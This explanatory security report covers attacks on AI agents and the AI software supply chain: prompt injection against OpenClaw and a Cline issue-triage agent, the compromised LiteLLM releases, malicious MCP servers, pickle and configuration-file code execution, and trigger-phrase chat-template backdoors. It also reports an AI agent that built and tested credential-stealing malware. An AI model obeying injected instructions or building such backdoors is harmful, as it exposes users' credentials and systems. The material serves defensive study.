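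The number of techniques in an attack is a poor guide to its danger, since an attacker who needs only two steps may well be more dangerous than one who needs ten. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of the AI company Anthropic matched a year of investigations to ATT&CK in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* and questioned the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques pose a greater risk.

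### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines. It reads messages and web pages, runs commands, and gains new abilities from add-ons called skills. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map four attacks on it, all of them the work of security researchers:

| Attack | Way in | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed controls, 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet | A researcher read credentials in the configuration file and prompted the agent to use its skills | Full control of the container, the isolated environment around the agent |
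| Poisoned skill, 26 January | Researchers put a skill with a hidden prompt on a public registry | The agent followed the prompt and ran their code | Access to the user's system, including any credentials there |
| Malicious link, 1 February | The user opened a web page | The page connected to OpenClaw's local gateway and changed the agent's settings | Commands on the host machine, outside the sandbox |
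| Hidden prompt, 3 February | The agent read a web page | The model called a tool that ran a script, which added instructions to later system prompts | Lasting remote control of the agent |

The second attack also exploited trust in the registry. Flaws in the registry's programming interface helped the researchers make the skill look trustworthy, and the skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the fourth attack, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer imitated the markers that separate parts of the model's input, so that text from a web page looked like part of OpenClaw's control scheme.

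MITRE found that the same techniques recurred: direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques". They are good candidates for defence, but some attacks may not need a given technique, even a common one. Judging by MITRE's summaries, three of the attacks used prompts but the malicious link did not, so a perfect filter for prompt injection would not have stopped it.

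All four attacks, however, used OpenClaw's own capabilities against its user. The agent could read untrusted text and run commands with few restrictions, and it stored web pages, user commands and skill output in the same memory without recording how much to trust each. Limiting what the agent may do would therefore have hindered every attack. Those limits should be enforced outside the agent's settings, because the malicious link worked partly by turning off the request for user confirmation.

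MITRE recommends restricting tools once untrusted data enters the model's input, for example by asking the user to approve each action. This suits a personal assistant, which can work normally until it opens an untrusted web page, better than it suits the support agent. Nearly everything the support agent reads comes from strangers, so someone would have to approve almost every action.

MITRE's February table listed countermeasures for three techniques as "still under investigation". One of these, modifying an agent's configuration, was among the most common techniques in the study. By July, ATLAS included a red-team exercise against it, in which testers attempt unauthorised changes and the team then improves access controls, change approval and monitoring.

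MITRE also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". That description is too narrow, since any agent with a settings file and the ability to run commands could have similar weaknesses. But the frequencies may not apply to other agents, because they come from four demonstrations in ten days by researchers testing one new and popular product. Criminals might choose other techniques. OpenClaw's developers have since combined ATLAS with data-flow diagrams in a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent and its skill marketplace. They invite readers to propose attack chains.

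### Three paths to the customer database

The appliance company can draw a similar tree for its support agent. Suppose the attacker's goal is to steal other customers' records within the next year, and the team finds three paths. The probabilities here are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps on its path have succeeded.

| Path | First step | Second step | Last step | Whole path |
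|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | A thief gets an engineer's password (0.10) | The thief replaces the model with a doctored one (0.5) | The doctored model asks for strangers' records and the database returns them (0.8) | 4% |
| Hidden instruction | An attacker gets a malicious message past the input filter (0.2) | The model follows it and writes a query for strangers' records (0.3) | The database returns them (0.5) | 3% |
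| Malicious package | A compromised package enters the agent's software, as attackers managed with LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models (0.05) | The package's code obtains the agent's database access (0.6) | The code requests strangers' records and the database returns them (0.8) | 2.4% |

ATT&CK would help the team with the stolen password, ATLAS with the doctored model and the hidden instruction, and both with the package. Every step on a path must succeed for the attack to work (an AND), so the team multiplies the steps' probabilities. The first path, for example, has a 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of success.

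The three paths are joined by an OR, so the attack succeeds if any one of them does. If the paths are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.976, or about 0.909, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.1%.

Now suppose the company can afford one of two defences. It could remove the first path completely, perhaps by making a stolen password useless without a physical key. Alternatively, it could work on the last step, which is much the same in all three paths: the database returns records that belong to someone other than the logged-in customer. The company could take away the agent's general access and make the database demand proof of which customer is logged in before it answers. If that makes the last step ten times less likely on every path, the results are:

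| Defence | Chance that at least one path succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| First path removed | 5.3% |
| Last step ten times less likely on all paths | 0.9% |

The shared step is the better place to defend, even though the defence there is imperfect and the other defence removes the first path completely. A tenfold reduction isn't necessary, since cutting the last step by about 42% on each path would already match removing the first path.

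The database has to perform the check itself, because on the third path the attacker's code runs inside the agent and could skip a check in the agent's own program. Even with this check, the code could collect the records of customers who log in while it is there, which is one reason to assume only partial protection.

### What breaks the calculation

The 0.9% result depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that estimating each step separately captures how the steps affect one another. Suppose the team chose 0.5 for replacing the model without realising that every engineer's password also opens the model store. The second step is then certain once the first succeeds. This doubles the path's chance of success to 8% and raises the total from 9.1% to 12.9%.

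If one cause, such as a careless administrator, tends to make all three paths succeed together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the paths were independent, because the successes fall in the same years. With these path probabilities, it could be as low as 4%, the chance of the most likely path. It can't exceed 9.4%, the sum of the three, so the 9.1% estimate, which assumes independence, is already close to the worst case.

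When several paths rely on the same defence, a single failure can expose them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has switched off the database check, perhaps to fix an outage, and forgotten to restore it. With the check off, all three paths return to their old probabilities. Allowing for that possibility, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.94% + 0.1 × 9.1%, or about 1.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. The company should monitor the check and keep some protection on the earlier steps.

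A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. If every step were half as likely as estimated, the chance of a theft without new defences would be about 1.2%. If every step were twice as likely, with each probability capped at 100%, the chance would be about 45%. All nine estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but a factor of two is not a large error for events that a company has rarely or never seen. MITRE suggests using technique maturity as a stand-in for likelihood, but the appliance company cannot determine from a rating of Realized whether a step's probability should be 0.05 or 0.2.

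The comparison between defences is more reliable than the totals. With the high estimates, removing the first path lowers the chance from 45% to 32%, while the tenfold cut to the last step lowers it to about 5%. The last step is also the better one to defend with the low estimates. The ranking of the three paths is far less certain, because small changes to the inputs could put any of them first. A team can use the tree to choose where to defend, as long as it tries a range of numbers and doesn't present the total as a forecast.

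Attackers also respond to defences. The 5.3% figure for removing the first path holds only if the thief who wanted a password gives up. A determined thief might turn to hidden instructions instead, and could send hundreds of differently worded messages with little effort. The 3% estimate for that path would then be too low, because the team made it for attackers who had other options.

Attackers may also look for a path that the team left out. A thief who finds the database well protected could try to copy the ticket archive instead, where customers may have typed their names and addresses. The database check doesn't protect that archive. If this path had a 3% chance of success, the total would rise from 0.9% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the missing path. The team therefore needs to redraw the tree after adding a major defence, starting with the other places that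 hold the same data.

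## Attacks through packages, release systems and serving software

The third path in the appliance company's attack tree began with a compromised package such as LiteLLM. Attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. Both times they published under the project's real name, so a user who checked the name saw nothing wrong.

### How code becomes a package

A package registry is a public collection of software that other programs can reuse. Python programmers mostly use the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript programmers use npm. When a developer installs a package such as LiteLLM, the installer looks up the name, downloads the newest suitable version and fetches any other packages it needs. Anyone who can publish under that name can put code on the machine of everyone who installs the next version.

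Many projects publish packages automatically through their CI/CD system, often called a build system. On GitHub, a file called a workflow lists the steps to take and the events that start them, such as a new commit. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine, ending with the upload of the package to the registry. The upload needs credentials, so the project stores them as secrets that the build system passes to the workflow. Often, any code that runs in the workflow can read them, including a testing tool that somebody else wrote.

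Most of these credentials are tokens, strings of characters that prove who is making a request. The harm a thief can do with a token depends on what it permits (its scope) and how long it lasts. The owner can revoke a token to make every copy useless, whereas deleting the file that contained it leaves any other copies working.

### Why thieves want an AI gateway

LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from a company's applications to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the company's own machines, and tracks the spending. Each application no longer needs its own set of keys. But this also puts an AI system's most valuable keys in one place, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

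Thieves can immediately use such keys to send their own requests to an expensive model at the victim's expense, a practice security researchers call "LLMjacking".

According to Cornelißen, the malware in October's release collected cloud credentials, build-system secrets, passwords saved in browsers and the model providers' keys in the gateway's database. It also ran in programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Python lets a package install a small file whose code runs whenever Python starts. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the release used this feature to run the credential stealer. A second startup file opened a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way into the computer.

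### From a leaked key to a malicious release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the attack. On 27 May somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and submit it as pull requests (proposed changes that others can review). Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

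It still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when an attacker entered the platform with it and found the GitHub token that the agents used to submit pull requests. The token belonged to the GitHub organisation owner's account and nobody had limited its scope, so it gave full control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that this type of token bypasses the check.

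That night the attacker added commits to temporary branches of internal repositories. The commits started workflows that sent out the secrets they could access, including tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the two workflow runs minutes later.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The first attempt used the normal approval process and failed because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change. They used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

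Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, about 1 hour and 43 minutes after it appeared. The infected container images, which package the gateway with everything it needs to run, remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

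Familiar controls could have interrupted the attack at every step:

| Attacker's step | What made it possible | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the master key | A public commit contained it | A scanner that blocks commits containing secrets |
| Enter the Agent Platform | The key still worked after 136 days | Immediate revocation, or a key that expires |
| Take control of the repositories | The platform held the owner's unrestricted token | A separate account for the agents that can only submit pull requests |
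| Steal the engineers' tokens | Workflows on temporary branches could read secrets | Secrets that only workflows on reviewed branches can read |
| Redirect the release | The owner's token could turn off restrictions | An owner's account that nobody uses for automation or daily work |
| Start and approve the release | Any two engineers' accounts were enough | Approval from a physical device |
| Infect users | Installers fetched the newest version | A waiting period before installing new releases |

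Revoking the master key would have been the easiest fix, but it would have blocked only this attack route. An attacker who found a bug in the Agent Platform could have taken the same token without the key. Limiting the token's permissions would have helped in both cases, and without the owner's permissions the attacker could not have turned off the restrictions on the release system.

None of these controls is specific to AI, but the agents' account needs some extra thought. An agent may work at any hour and on many repositories, so engineers are tempted to give it broad access. The appliance company's support agent had the same problem with its customer database.

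### Why two approvals failed

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, likewise reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to push and approve the malicious packages.

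A rule like this is meant to ensure that two people have looked at a release, but GitHub could check only that two accounts had approved it. Suppose each engineer has a 5% chance of losing a token each year. If the thefts were independent, the chance of an attacker getting both tokens would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if one break-in at the build system exposes both, the chance is close to 5%, and the second approval adds almost no protection.

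The physical device was a better second check, because an attacker with a stolen token would still have had to reach the office. But Jensen and Wang concede that an attacker could have used the owner's token to remove this rule too. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. The device might therefore have made the attack easier to notice without preventing it. To prevent it, the company would have had to keep the rule where nobody could change it with the owner's token, such as in a separate system with its own administrators.

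According to the later account, one token could override both the restrictions on the release repository and the approval rule, so there is little reason to call these controls independent. In its first notice, which LiteLLM has since marked as partly inaccurate, the company wrote that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls.

Signatures didn't help users either. The company's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version, so its signature was valid. In November LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key that somebody could steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the key because the pipeline signed the malicious version.

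### The March compromise

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran to check for known vulnerabilities. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March attackers changed the version tags in the repository that build systems use to run Trivy to point to a malicious release. A tag is a label that a project's maintainers can move to different code. A commit hash is a fingerprint of the exact contents, so a build system that identifies a tool by its hash continues to run the old code when somebody moves the tag.

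The poisoned scanner collected credentials from the build systems that ran it, which let the attackers publish releases of LiteLLM. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, traces both compromises to a single credential that its owner knew was unsafe and had replaced, but had not fully revoked.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. A second followed soon after, and both were live for about 40 minutes. A user found the malware by accident when their computer ran out of memory. The malware had started a new Python process, which ran the malware's startup file again and started another process, and so on. Proulx (2026) describes in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* how the attackers then used a maintainer's account to suppress the disclosure and expose 70 private repositories.

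| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way to the release | A poisoned security scanner | An agent platform's GitHub token |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Official container images | Not affected | Infected |
| First discovery | A user's computer ran out of memory | A security researcher's report |
| Reported reach | More than 2,500 organisations | About 49,000 downloads |

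The last row does not show which attack was worse. October's figure comes from the security company Wiz, as cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Build systems often download the same package many times, so 49,000 downloads could mean far fewer victims. Some of the thefts still seem to have been real, because within about four and a half hours of the release the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

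The figure for the March attack took much longer to establish. The security company CloudSEK published it on 11 August, and *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) explains that it came from stolen data the attackers had left in public. The blog also counts about 434,000 build pipelines, but SOCRadar describes the same number as files. A single pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines may be much lower. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that research groups' estimates of the scale vary considerably.

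Investigators later linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members. The October attacker remains unidentified.

After March the company rebuilt its release system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments, stronger security gates and a safer separation between releases. These measures make it harder for a bad tool in the pipeline to steal publishing credentials. They protect much less against someone with the owner's permissions, who can change the pipeline itself.

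### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves from many malicious releases by pinning, which means telling the installer exactly which version to fetch. Careful teams also record the package's hash, so the installer rejects a file with different contents. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because the image used pinned dependencies. The October attacker infected the image directly, so only users who had pinned the image itself to an earlier version were safe.

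A team that pins its packages still has to update them eventually. If it waits a day before installing any new release, it will avoid malicious versions that others find quickly. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises. But if everyone waited, the March malware might have gone undetected for longer, because a user found it by installing the infected release. Security companies that scan new releases reduce this problem, as Upwind's quick report suggests.

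Waiting also delays urgent repairs. Around the time of the March attack, LiteLLM had a separate, serious flaw in the code that checks users' keys. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as vulnerable. These include 1.83.0, the clean version released after the attack, so a team that moved to it and stayed there was safe from the malware but still had the flaw. Teams need a faster route for security fixes, ideally one in which somebody checks that the announcement is genuine and reviews the changes.

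Having fewer dependencies also helps. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official package for Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that campaign explains that its gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without installing the package.

All of these controls work for AI software as they do for other software, but an inventory of dependencies may need to cover more places. Data scientists often install packages in notebooks and on training machines that release pipelines don't check, and those machines may hold cloud credentials and private datasets.

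### Agents inside the build system

Some projects now run AI agents in their build systems to sort bug reports, review pull requests or write fixes. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, because anyone can file a report on a public repository. If the agent also has access to secrets or can run commands, a stranger may be able to use prompt injection to obtain those secrets or run their own commands.

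Suppose the appliance company publishes some of its code and uses an agent to sort issues. The attack would work as follows:

1. A stranger opens an issue whose text contains an instruction to the agent.
2. The new issue starts a workflow, which copies the text into the agent's prompt.
3. The model treats the stranger's instruction as part of its task.
4. The agent uses its tools to do what the instruction asks, such as reading a secret or changing a file.

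GitHub already guards against a similar attack that uses code. When an outsider submits a pull request from their own copy of a repository, GitHub normally withholds secrets from the workflow that the request triggers, because that workflow may run the outsider's code. A new issue contains only text, so GitHub can give the workflow it triggers the project's own privileges. This is reasonable when a conventional program stores or displays the text, but a language model may act on instructions in it.

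In December 2025 the developers of Cline, a popular coding agent, added an AI agent to sort new issues. The agent could run commands, and its workflow put each issue's title into the prompt. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could reach the project's release credentials by putting an instruction in an issue title. The sorting workflow shared a cache of build files with the release workflow, so a tricked agent could fill the cache with doctored files that the release workflow would later load.

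Cline removed the agent but did not at first revoke all the exposed credentials. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access.

The case resembles an older weakness called script injection. If a workflow pastes an issue's title into a command, a stranger can write a title that the computer runs as code. Programmers prevent this by passing the title separately, as data that the computer never executes. This defence needs adapting for language models, because a model receives its instructions and the stranger's text together. Labelling the stranger's text may help the model tell them apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore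 instructions in that text.

Separating privileges works without any change. The company could deny the sorting agent access to secrets, commands and any shared cache, and let it answer only with the label "bug", "question" or "request". Ordinary code would check the answer and apply the label. A successful prompt injection would then, at worst, produce the wrong label.

An agent that writes code is harder to confine, because its output can be almost any change to a program. Human review before a pull request is merged into the product would catch some harmful changes, but some teams have dropped that review to save time. On 27 May, the day the master key leaked, LiteLLM published a post about a background agent built to handle 30% of its backlog. LiteLLM describes it as merging pull requests "with no human in the loop". There is no evidence that anyone attacked that agent through its prompts,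 but a team that works this way loses a check that could stop a misled model's changes from being released.

Teams can also keep credentials out of an agent's reach. The agent sends its request to a small separate program, which accepts only a few kinds of action, such as submitting a pull request to one repository, and adds the token. An attacker who tricks the agent could still misuse those actions but could not steal the token. The token still needs a narrow scope in case somebody breaks into the separate program.

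### Tool servers and skills

Agents can use add-ons called skills and tool servers. A skill is a set of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. A tool server offers functions, such as sending an email or searching a database, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. People download both from public collections, as they do packages, and both can harm users in the same way. In September 2025, researchers found that postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, had started sending a hidden copy of every message to its developer. Its earlier versions had been harmless, so a user who inspected it once and then accepted updates would have missed the change.

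Pinning, code review and scanning apply to the code in these add-ons as they do to any other package. Isolation also applies, and would prevent an email tool from accessing files it does not need.

The text in an add-on needs a new kind of review. A tool server describes each function in plain language to help the model choose when to use it, and a skill consists mainly of instructions. Either can contain a prompt injection, as the poisoned OpenClaw skill did, and a conventional scanner for dangerous code may miss it. A reviewer has to consider what a model might do after reading the text, then test it with a real agent.

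Pinning may also fail for a tool server that runs on someone else's computer. Its operator can change the code or the tool descriptions without releasing a new version, and the user has no file to compare. A team can save the descriptions it approved and block the server if they change, but this won't detect changes to the hidden code. Running a reviewed copy on the company's own machines is safer for a tool that handles customers' data.

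A user who can register a tool may also be able to run commands on the server. In April 2026, the security company OX Security warned that Anthropic's MCP software runs whatever command it receives when starting a tool server on the same machine. In LiteLLM's gateway, anyone with a valid key could use this function, so an employee who was only allowed to ask a model questions might have been able to run commands on the server. LiteLLM now limits the function to administrators.

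### Flaws in the gateway itself

Attackers can also target a gateway that a company installed from a genuine release. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly 300 (9.6%) accepted a default master key or required no login.

The researchers then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's source code for ways to run commands on the server. They found two main flaws:

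- The gateway's MCP entry point accepted any made-up token and opened a valid session. The researchers confirmed that this worked on hundreds of gateways.
- A logged-in attacker could run code with full control of the server through custom guardrails, which are checks on prompts and answers that users of the gateway can write themselves.

An attacker could combine the guardrail flaw with a default key to log in, take over the server and steal the cloud credentials on it. The appliance company's database check would not protect the company's model keys from this attack, because the gateway holds them.

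The default keys and the false token have long-established remedies. The installation program can generate a different master key for each gateway, every entry point can verify the login, and a firewall can block outsiders from a server that only the company's applications need. Dynamic testing would also apply, but it has to probe the MCP entry point as well as the usual web pages.

Many teams will want to write their own guardrails to make models safer, but code that users can edit needs the same isolation as any other untrusted program, with no access to the gateway's keys or the cloud account. A reviewer who looks only at the model's behaviour might approve a guardrail because it blocks harmful prompts, without checking what else its code could do.

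LiteLLM has also changed how it distributes security fixes. A public fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and the company argues that AI agents let them exploit it before users upgrade. In November the company opened a private registry that gives some organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before they are released to the public. This gives those organisations time to upgrade, but everyone else runs vulnerable software for longer, and the private registry becomes another release system to protect.

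## Model files that run code

The appliance company's support agent began as an open-weight model that someone else had published. Some model files contain instructions that run on the computer that opens the file, and others come with small programs that run while the model is in use. Engineers know that a package contains code, but they often treat a downloaded model as data. A malicious model can steal credentials much as the malicious LiteLLM releases did.

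### How loading a model can run a program

A trained model in a computer's memory consists of large arrays of numbers, called tensors, and the objects that connect them. To save the model, a program converts them into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Loading the model reverses this process.

Some formats store only the numbers and a table of their names and shapes, so the loading program supplies all the code. Other formats, including Python's built-in pickle, store steps for rebuilding the objects. A pickle file is a list of simple instructions that Python carries out one by one. Most do routine work, such as adding an item to a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out three kinds that an attacker can misuse:

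- Import instructions fetch a function or other object from the Python software on the machine.
- Invocation instructions call a function with values taken from the file.
- Alteration instructions change an existing object, which may lie outside the model.

Pickle has these instructions so that it can save almost any Python object. For example, a library with an unusual kind of network layer can name the function that rebuilds that layer. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command. Python then runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

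Programmers have published warnings about this since 2011, but pickle is convenient and old models remain in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, contained pickle files. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. This suggests that new publishers mostly choose other formats, but the second figure leaves out older repositories, so it doesn't show that pickle use has fallen by four-fifths. The most popular of the new pickle files still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

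### What safer formats leave open

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of them, but no code to run. GGUF followed in 2023. It stores the weights and the model's settings in one file and is popular for running language models on personal computers. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format.

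Along with the weights, a user downloads a configuration file that describes the model's architecture. If the architecture is new, the user's software may have no code for it, so the configuration file can point to Python files in the model's repository. Hugging Face's transformers library runs those files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. A user who turns it on runs the publisher's code, even if the weights are in a safe format.

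This kind of safeguard can also fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, another of the company's libraries, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), published the month before, describes a flaw with a similar effect.

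On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog described an attack that used a model's configuration file. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's code, which ran before the loader read any weights. The code collected credentials from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company might not block uploads to Hugging Face because its servers download models from the same site.

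The repository also contained the same code in two pickle files, and a template that tried to run commands. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block those pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template. Neither protection helps a user who has agreed to run the repository's Python files.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test ran the code on its own machine and published its API key, database password and task list. The leak makes JFrog's conclusion fairly convincing, though nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

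Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, and a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

### Chat templates

A language model processes a conversation as one sequence. Before every reply, a small program called a chat template builds this sequence and marks which parts came from the application's operator, the user and the model. GGUF stores the template in the same file as the weights. Safetensors models usually have it in a separate file, so choosing safetensors doesn't remove the risk of a malicious template.

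An attacker can change a model's chat template to add instructions that the user never sees. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, did this with fewer than ten extra lines. Their template inserted the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's own when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, and worked normally otherwise.

The tests covered 18 models from seven families. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and attempts to make models include an attacker's web address succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably decline. The attack left the weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not have revealed it.

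The attack also worked on agents, though less evenly. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, it succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's rate was lower because of how it handles its written reasoning, and Fogel and colleagues saw no explicit refusals. Marking outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the template's instruction arrives as part of the trusted prompt. On another benchmark, a stronger warning to the model cut Mistral's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

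Sandboxing the template does not solve the problem either, because a sandbox stops a template from running commands on the computer, and these templates only add text. Limits outside the model, such as the appliance company's database check, would still work.

A team can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one from the model's original developer. The added lines would stand out, but so would legitimate changes, such as a company's own safety instructions. Third parties make many GGUF files from the developer's original weights, so a team may first have to find out which original to use. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning on the example they documented. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

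### A hidden program and a later update

Within months, attackers were using altered templates on Hugging Face. The security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the five malicious models Malspark found, which came from two accounts and had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

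Two of the models, both from an account called Mir2k, each had a Windows program attached to the end of the file. A GGUF file records where its weights are, and the software that runs the model ignores anything after them, so the program was harmless on its own. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because the weights must fill a safetensors file exactly.

The altered chat template made the model begin every answer with a command. The attack depended on a user pasting that command into Windows, where it would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could then steal browser passwords and control the computer remotely.

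Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and altered the templates on the 26th. A scanner that checked templates only at upload would have passed both models. A team that reviewed the first version and then accepted updates would have received the altered templates, much as users of the postmark-mcp email tool received a harmful update. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that earlier downloads contain the hidden program but not the trigger. A check for extra data at the end of the file would have found the program as soon as the models were uploaded.

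The other three models, identical copies from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with access to the command line could do this without the user copying anything. Malspark could not recover the script that would have completed the attack.

The "2400+ victims" in the title of Malspark's report is an overstatement because, as Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the downloads, but some of those came before the templates changed, and even later users had to run the command to be harmed. The count kept rising until Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and Faisal gives a later total of 2,807. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another source of local models.

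### How scanners decide

Most model scanners concentrate on pickle files. The simplest method is to use a denylist. The scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and raises an alert if they import a function known to be dangerous. ModelScan works this way, so it misses dangerous functions that aren't on its list. Fickling uses an allowlist and raises an alert for anything not known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods.

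These lists work poorly for functions that have both good and bad uses. Python's getattr function, for example, looks up part of an object by name. Some attacks use it, but so do many harmless image-recognition models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the recent pickle files in the DITTO study "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

ModelTracer loads the model and traces actions such as starting another program or opening a network connection, so it doesn't judge the file by names alone. It has to run the suspect file, so it needs an isolated machine with no real credentials. An attacker may also write code that waits or does nothing when it detects a test environment.

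DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates loading a model file without executing the risky instructions. It then uses a language model to check whether the relevant steps fit the normal process of rebuilding a model. This lets DITTO distinguish a harmless use of getattr from an attack.

Unlike a scanner, a restricted loader enforces its rules while loading the file and blocks any function that isn't on its allowlist. PyTorch's weights-only loader uses one short allowlist for all models. PickleBall makes a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library by analysing the library's source code.

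The table combines results from two studies. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models in 2025, and Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models in 2026. For the restricted loaders, a false alarm means the loader refused or failed to load a harmless model.

| Study | Tool | Attacks missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ModelScan | 10.7 | 6.3 |
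| 2025 | ModelTracer | 47.6 | 0 |
| 2025 | PyTorch weights-only loader | 0 | 37.7 |
| 2025 | PickleBall | 0 | 20.2 |
| 2026 | ModelScan | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 2026 | PickleScan | 0 | 28.7 |
| 2026 | Fickling | 1.2 | 99.5 |
| 2026 | DITTO | 0 | 0.7 |

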